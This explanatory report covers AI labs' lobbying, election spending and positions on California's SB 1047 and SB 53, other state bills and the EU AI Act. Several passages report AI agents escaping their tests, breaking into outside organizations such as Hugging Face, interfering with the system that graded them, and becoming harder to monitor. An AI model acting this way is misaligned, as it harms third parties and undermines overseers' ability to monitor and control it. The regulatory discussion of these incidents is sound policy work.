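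The three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different accounting methods. The lobbying-law method counts federal lobbying, while the tax-code method can also include state lobbying and appeals to the general public. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, but it cannot explain the gap, because the three reported figures still add up to the same total. The watchdog may have added sums that outside lobbying firms reported separately. That would count the same money twice, since a company's own total should already include what it pays those firms.

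The disputed total also affects comparisons over time. The watchdog says combined spending rose 61% in a year, which is informative if the group counted both years the same way. Either way, Anthropic's reported spending clearly rose, from at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to about 42 times as much three years later.

Larger technology companies were spending on this scale long before the AI labs. Meta reported $5.1 million for that quarter of 2023, more than the $3.64 million that Anthropic and OpenAI reported together in 2026. But Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, advertising and competition, so their totals don't show how much went to AI. A specialist lab's $2 million may buy more attention to frontier safety than a larger company's $5 million.

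The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. Anthropic listed child safety, chip exports, the order renaming AI "super intelligence", and a bill to make data centers cover electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and several departments about cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Both lists include subjects that could make releases safer, but companies do not have to disclose in a filing whether they wanted a provision stronger or weaker.

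Spending is a poor measure of influence for other reasons too. The day after OpenAI published its blueprint, Altman met the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leaders of both chambers. Such meetings cost a company little and may matter more than a year of calls from a hired lobbyist. And an expensive campaign for a rule has no effect if officials had already decided to pass it.

Some of the money spent to influence AI policy supports regulation. Anthropic reported more lobbying than OpenAI in the quarter after it proposed a power to block releases, and the group that spent most on AI in the midterm elections supported stricter rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation and no accountability.

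### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups competed over AI policy in the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and Public First wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit reported on the results just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
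| **Candidates backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Winners** | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It lost some expensive races, including a Senate contest in South Carolina where it spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

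Winning candidates may also disappoint the donors who paid for the advertising. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Donors may still benefit if winners agree to meet them, or if other politicians avoid regulating AI for fear of becoming the next target. That fear could have a large effect that a count of wins and losses would not show. But in an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so many politicians may now fear voters more than donors.

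News reports often call this money "AI company" spending, but much of it came from individuals.

- OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs. Its president, Greg Brockman, personally gave Leading the Future $25 million.
- Anthropic gave Public First Action, the advocacy group in the Public First network, $40 million as a company. NDTV Profit also names Amodei himself as a funder of the network but gives no amount.
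- The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were among the other major donors to Leading the Future, which had raised $125 million by late September, according to Scripps News.
- Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections. Musk has many other political interests, so this total cannot be treated as xAI's spending on AI policy.

The distinction between a company's money and an executive's own matters legally and for accountability, since a company's board and investors can object to a corporate gift but have no say over a personal one. It matters less to a candidate under attack. Because Brockman is OpenAI's president, politicians who saw how his money was spent may well have assumed that the company approved.

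### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the state's main AI safety law and then ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big, a group that gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent over $8 million to defeat him, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs".

NDTV Profit calls the result perhaps Leading the Future's most prominent achievement. But the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so money cannot have been all that mattered. Voters may have preferred his opponent for reasons unrelated to AI, or the attacks may have worked and Public First's money may only have reduced the margin. We cannot tell from a single race which explanation is right.

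The effects on donors are clearer. After OpenAI employees protested strongly, Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The campaign also mobilized supporters of AI safety. Winning the seat may therefore have considerably harmed Leading the Future's later campaigns, though other legislators could still conclude that writing an AI safety law is bad for their careers.

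### Why Anthropic says it gives

When it made its second gift, Anthropic said that governments must start building the capacity to contain AI's risks now because doing so takes time. It wants policymakers and candidates to propose stronger safeguards, and it described the gift as one way of "trying to raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". It also repeated that the money could not be used to influence any candidate's election.

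Critics of money in politics worry about this spending even when it is well intended. Tiffany Muller, president of the campaign-finance group End Citizens United, told Scripps News that she had never seen spending on this scale and that AI companies had evidently decided elections were worth millions. Leicht objects more specifically to Anthropic's political campaigning, because he thinks it makes people less likely to believe the company's warnings about its own models.

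The restriction on Anthropic's gifts also limits election spending less than it seems to. If a group plans to spend $40 million on public education and $40 million on elections, and one donor pays for all the education, the group can spend every other donor's money on elections. Public First Action had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic. The wider network says it spent more than $63 million promoting candidates. If none of Anthropic's money went to that purpose, Public First Action could have supplied at most $40 million of it, and the network's super PACs must have raised at least $23 million from other sources. This is quite possible, as super PACs have their own donors, but Anthropic's support still left the network with more to spend on candidates.

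Public First has received money from Anthropic but does not simply repeat the company's positions. Its co-founder Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the three-year freeze on state laws that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The bill that Anthropic has since shared with Congress would also override some state laws.

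## How have labs acted on state laws in the US?

A lab commits itself to more by taking a position on a state bill, which has an exact text and a voting date, than by calling for regulation in general terms. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic gave it only cautious approval after lawmakers had weakened it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a much lighter California bill, SB 53, days before its final vote. OpenAI later supported that law, and in September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills that the legislature had already passed. On the whole, the two companies have backed requirements to publish information more readily than requirements that would let a state act against a dangerous model.

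### Anthropic's conditions for SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to write a safety plan before training and be able to shut the model down. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

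Wiener said the bill put into law what the largest companies had already promised (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). That was true of the safety plans, which 16 companies had promised at Seoul in May 2024. But under those promises, the companies could rewrite their plans whenever they liked, and no state official could sue them over a bad one. The bill gave state officials the power to sue, and most of Anthropic's objections concerned that power.

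In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers made every change on a long list. The early version would have let the state seek large penalties before any harm had occurred, using standards written by a new agency. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew what the right standards were. Its own leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

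Anthropic proposed that each company design and publish its own plan and face penalties for lying about it. If a catastrophe then happened partly because the plan fell short of best practice, the company would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic argued that AI differs from a laptop because a developer can train a model to refuse. A court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it.

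This would give a lab a strong reason to prevent moderate disasters and a weaker one to prevent the worst. A company worth $10 billion has no more to lose from causing $100 billion in damage than from causing $10 billion. It also has little to fear from a careless plan if nothing goes wrong.

Wiener amended the bill in August. The state could now fine a developer only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments also removed the planned agency, criminal penalties for false statements, and a rule on uniform prices. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that Wiener said he had met the industry's core concerns, though not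 every request.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried about the audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. This qualified support was consistent with Anthropic's warning in July that it might not support a partly amended bill. But the letter would have been less useful than a plain endorsement to a governor who wanted a reason to sign.

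### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the amended bill without asking for further changes. It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had more expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the last argument tired because the law would cover any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns.

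OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting itself, because the licensing agency Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 was a federal one. But if OpenAI really objected to states making the rules, its next request to Washington should have been for binding federal rules. In March 2025 it instead asked for voluntary testing and protection from state laws, which suggests that the federal rules it wanted at that time were also weaker.

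The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom (2024) vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might become just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He also did not hold to his objection about large models. SB 53, which became law a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ more in what they require.

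### SB 53 and what lawmakers removed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Anthropic welcomed the group's draft report and said governments could require labs to publish their safety policies and tests without slowing innovation. Wiener based SB 53 on the final report. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not mislead the public about those risks.

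The table compares both bills with Anthropic's July 2024 requests. The details of SB 53 come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analyzed the bill days before the legislature finished.

| Anthropic's request in 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let each company decide what its plan contains | Plan must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides, but must cover set topics |
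| Share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan contributed | Quality of the plan helps decide whether the company took reasonable care | No such clause |
| Create no new AI agency | Planned agency removed, but a nine-member board kept | Existing state offices receive the reports |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
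| Drop checks on large cloud computing customers | Kept | No such clause |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept in a lighter form | Left out |

SB 53 included nearly everything Anthropic had asked for except shared liability, which the company had called the core of its proposal. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let labs declare very weak practices and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 improves on that by requiring labs to follow the practices they declare, but a lab can still comply with a weak framework, such as one that promises only one test a year.

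Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the bill's duties. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Under the final wording, losing control of a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

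Because of that change, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have counted as a loss of control under SB 53, since nobody was hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, and the agents did interfere with the system that graded them. But the developer must report such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which leaves plenty of room for argument.

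Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. KQED called it the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic said SB 53 avoided the prescriptive technical rules of SB 1047 and would stop competition from pushing labs to disclose less. It also asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. In 2024 it had wanted officials to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it, so its position on this point had become stricter.

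Endorsing the bill still carried limited risk for Anthropic, since by its own account the bill mostly required what the company already did. Some rivals would have had more to change, as is common with regulation. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging startups. However, the law has a revenue threshold that exempts startups from its heaviest requirements.

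In August 2025, OpenAI's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California accept other governments' frameworks in place of its own rules. A company that signed the European Union's Code of Practice would be presumed to comply with the state's rules, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI (2025) argued that inconsistent state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The proposal would have saved some paperwork if the code and the California bill required similar things, but it would also have made the state law hardest to enforce where it required more than the code.

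The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, while three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless lawmakers made changes. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic was the first major lab to publish a plan for complying with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### OpenAI's subpoenas

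In 2025 OpenAI also sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofit groups that had criticized it. Transformer, citing NBC News, reports that the company was looking for links to Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing it, and found none. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas.

The groups saw the subpoenas as an attack. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called them an attempt to bully critics and discourage them from speaking. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said the subpoena to the group Encode "doesn't seem great".

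A company fighting a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is funding its critics, and legislators would want to know too. But Encode had co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and a small group has to pay lawyers to answer a broad demand for documents. Whatever OpenAI intended, its subpoenas could lead other groups to conclude that working on a bill it disliked might bring legal costs, and fewer people might then be willing to help write one. The subpoenas do not show what OpenAI thought of any particular clause.

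### The endorsements of 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act is mainly a disclosure law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A political network that OpenAI's president funds had meanwhile campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's author. In September, Lehane listed SB 315 among the frontier safety measures OpenAI had supported, but he didn't say when OpenAI first supported it.

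On September 9 Lehane endorsed four more California bills. The legislature had already passed them, so they needed only Newsom's signature. Support at that stage can still help, because the governor may veto a bill as he did SB 1047, but it comes too late to affect the legislature's vote. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four, though he does not name them, and this does not mean that OpenAI had opposed them.

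Most of the four bills would mainly bind somebody other than OpenAI:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- AB 1864 would make companies that produce synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use.

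An earlier version of AB 1405, described by the Senate Judiciary Committee, required auditors to enroll from January 2027 before carrying out audits required by other state laws. AB 1405 would not itself require labs to be audited. Nor does SB 53, because lawmakers removed the clause requiring audits. SB 1119 does require audits, but they concern children's safety, not catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in August that it strongly supported SB 1119.

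Two of OpenAI's other requests would bind it more directly. Lehane supports independent audits in a frontier safety bill that Massachusetts legislators were still considering. This is one of the few cases where OpenAI backed a costly duty before the vote. He also writes that OpenAI had asked California to require labs to notify anyone whose systems their models break into. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported on the company's request to the state in August. The notice rule would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 largely did not cover.

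| Bill | Opposed it or asked for changes | Supported it before the final vote | Supported it afterwards, or at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | OpenAI opposed; Anthropic asked for changes; Google and Meta raised concerns | Anthropic, cautiously | – |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | OpenAI wanted other frameworks to count | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | – | – | Anthropic, OpenAI |
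| SB 315 (Illinois) | – | – | OpenAI |
| SB 813 (with the governor in September 2026) | – | – | OpenAI |
| AB 1405 (with the governor in September 2026) | – | – | OpenAI |
| Massachusetts bill (pending in September 2026) | – | OpenAI, for its audits | – |

### Why OpenAI changed its position

Lehane's explanation is that AI models had recently become much more capable. This plausibly explains why OpenAI began to ask for mandatory testing. The attack on Hugging Face probably added urgency, but it cannot explain why OpenAI supported three state laws in June, a month before the attack. But the industry already knew about the risks. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse in cybersecurity and biology might be only one to three years away, and OpenAI had access to much the same evidence.

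Public pressure may have affected the timing, but 77% of Californians already favored mandatory safety tests in a poll that Transformer reported in October 2025, nearly a year before the September endorsements. If public opinion was decisive, OpenAI still needed an embarrassing incident before acting on it.

The weaker bill texts explain more of OpenAI's shift from opposition to support. It opposed a bill with audits, a standard of care and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and later supported a law with none of these. By then it already had to obey SB 53, so it gave up almost nothing by supporting the law. The notice rule and OpenAI's support for the Massachusetts audits count against this explanation. If OpenAI keeps supporting the audits until a final vote, it will be harder to argue that it accepts only light rules.

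OpenAI also wants to shape a federal standard, as Lehane says openly when he argues for "reverse federalism". This explains why OpenAI supports SB 813 even though it would prefer Congress to require such assessments. A company that expects a national law to copy state laws has good reason to help choose which ones. Lehane adds that harmonizing the rules does not mean freezing them, but this is hard to reconcile with the proposal in OpenAI's blueprint to override state laws.

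Weaker bills and the hope of a federal law explain most of OpenAI's endorsements, but its 2026 requests for stricter duties fit better with real concern about what its models could do. Anthropic has been more consistent: it asked for a particular kind of law in 2024 and endorsed a similar one in 2025, though without the liability clause that would have cost it the most after a disaster.

### Utah's bill and the case for one national rule

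The case for a national rule is strongest where state laws conflict. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and small companies are the least able to afford lawyers in every state.

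This argument is much weaker for frontier safety. Utah's HB 286, which the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced, used the same training threshold as California's SB 53, the same revenue threshold for the heaviest duties and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A lab that complied with SB 53 would have had little more to do for the frontier part of HB 286, and small companies would have been exempt from most of it.

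The White House nonetheless told the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that cannot pass. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the White House's opposition evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

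Fiefia argues that states act because Congress has not, and that Congress can learn from their experiments. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state power over matters such as fraud and children's safety. OpenAI proposed a similar division in 2024. Fiefia and OpenAI differ over what should happen until Congress acts, and no one on the panel was confident that it would pass a comprehensive law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. Companies would then get a common standard, and the public would keep its existing protections.

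Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session. Labs that support SB 53 could then endorse nearly the same duties before a vote, in a state where the White House has already tried to block those duties.

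## How do labs deal with regulators in the European Union and Britain?

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the 27 member states. Labs can ask Congress to override an American state's AI law, but no higher legislature can override the EU's. Britain has no comparable law and relies mainly on agreements with the companies. By December 2026, the EU had used the Act to question labs that had avoided informal talks, while British testers had already examined an advanced model that European officials had only discussed in meetings.

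### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build with them. The duties on new models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) divides these duties into two groups.

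| Type of model | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities |
| A model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity |

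The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Anthropic later proposed to Congress. The Act turns much of what labs promised at the White House and in Seoul into legal duties, but it sets no test score at which a company must withhold a model.

A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a lab with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. That 3% is about four times the share of revenue the same lab would lose by paying the FRONTIER Act's ordinary daily penalty for a year.

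Under Article 54, a foreign lab must appoint a representative, who answers officials' questions. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54* explains that the representative must also verify that the lab has drawn up its documentation and met its duties, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years. Friedl (2025) notes that EU laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices contain similar rules, which give people in Europe someone they can easily contact.

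If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must also end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, which can be an outside firm that serves many clients. A lab can therefore satisfy Article 54 without employing any safety researchers in Europe, and the rule mainly makes a foreign lab easier for regulators to question.

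### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper on the draft Act to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. Lawmakers were then considering whether general-purpose systems should count as high-risk, a category with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted by eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. TIME published OpenAI's paper in June 2023.

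OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It preferred to rely on a labeling rule.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded, because the text that lawmakers approved did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU* reproduces an extract from a TIME article, which says that several of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the final text. But that "final text" was the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, not the law itself, which came a year later.

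| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's position in 2023 | Final Act in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves | Lighter, separate duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with more for those that pose systemic risk |
| Do not treat systems as high-risk because their output looks human | Amendment left out | Labels for deepfakes, and chatbots must identify themselves |

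The final Act matches both requests, but it also gives OpenAI other duties, such as testing for systemic risk and publishing a summary of its training content. These duties would not follow from an argument about how customers use its models.

It is unclear how much the paper influenced the result. The Commission's original 2021 draft already classified AI by its use, so OpenAI was partly defending the existing design. Larger companies were making the same case, and three months after the paper, the member states' governments still wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had since "evolved substantially", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. ChatGPT's success had also changed the debate, and probably did more than any lobbying paper to convince lawmakers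 that general-purpose models needed their own rules.

OpenAI's argument was partly right, because a recruitment company that builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a model decides whom the tool will affect and who checks its decisions. But the company cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) examines how the final law divides duties among those who make a model, adapt it, build it into products and use it. This is more sensible than placing nearly all the duties on the last company in the chain.

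### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code explaining how a company could meet them. The chairs of the safety chapter say the drafting took nine months, in a statement reproduced by Future of Life Institute. Labs commented on the drafts, as did academics, civil society groups and companies that build on the models, according to the institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The experts published the Code on July 10, 2025.

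The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The transparency chapter is largely a form for describing a model. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, assess each model against it, send the AI Office a report on the model and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while California's law normally allows 15 days to report an incident.

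AI companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but they must meet the legal duties behind it either way. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), signatories get a simpler way to prove compliance and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, since a company can comply in other ways, but the Commission had put companies that refused at a disadvantage.

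| Chapters signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and others |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Google signed while warning that the Code and the EU's AI Act could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three Chinese companies as non-signatories without giving their reasons.

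Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a lab cares about safety, because the lab must comply with the AI Act anyway and signing makes that easier. xAI's choice is more informative because it accepted the chapter on dangerous models but rejected the one on copyright, which could restrict its training data. This suggests that the copyright rules were the greater commercial threat. But xAI gained little by rejecting them, as it must still show that it complies with the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

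### Lobbying records and the Digital Omnibus

Companies that lobby the EU's institutions estimate their yearly lobbying costs in a public Transparency Register, and Commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries and got a total of €151 million a year, with Meta the largest spender at €10 million. The total covers hundreds of companies and includes lobbying on subjects such as advertising and online shopping, so it does not show how much the labs spent lobbying on rules for frontier models.

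The public records also leave out what a company asked for. TIME obtained OpenAI's 2022 paper through a freedom of information request and published it only after Parliament had settled its position. If officials had to post such papers within a week, the company's critics could reply while it might still make a difference.

The same problem makes it hard to judge the lobbying over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed part of the Act in 2026. In July 2025, the heads of European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI had publicly asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for most high-risk systems were delayed to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028.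 From December 2, 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

The companies got a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems, but none for the general-purpose duties that apply to the labs themselves. Their campaign may have helped, but the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Frontier labs gained mainly through their customers, who had longer to build recruitment or credit tools on the labs' models before the strict rules applied.

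### The first requests for information

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a provider, order corrections or recall a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A regulation that took effect eight days later sets out how a provider must give technical access and how the Commission chooses outside experts to help, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

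Shortly before enforcement began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts now advises the Office (1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and in October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control.

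The Office sent its first requests for information that August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported the requests on August 26.

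The EU sent one set of information requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that such requests come before any formal investigation.

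Some leading developers received no security requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission had already had close dialogue with them. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, calls the supervision before August "very cooperative". This gives labs a good reason to talk to officials early, but it also means part of the supervision happens in conversations that nobody else can examine.

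*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks on outside organizations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. Virkkunen had said the previous week that the Office's questions to leading developers covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

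In November the Commission asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These are useful questions, though a lab might prefer not to answer some of them.

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty by mid-October. In late November it was still gathering information. An open letter summarized by Uuk urged EU leaders to support stronger steps, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare. They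 wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has 40 safety staff, so it will probably have to rely on the labs' word for many of these claims.

Virkkunen told reporters that the labs' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Amodei could reply that he has called for governments to have the power to stop such releases. The Commission already has a version of that power under the AI Act.

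### Does the Act cover an escape during a test?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models broke into three organizations in similar circumstances. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applies to these incidents, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

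The exemption exists to let researchers try out ideas without preparing legal paperwork for each one. That reason no longer applies when a test reaches somebody else's computers, so the official's reading fits the law's purpose better. A court might still hold the Commission to the wording, particularly if the lab never meant to sell the model. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Lawmakers in Brussels and California had both expected accidents mainly after a release.

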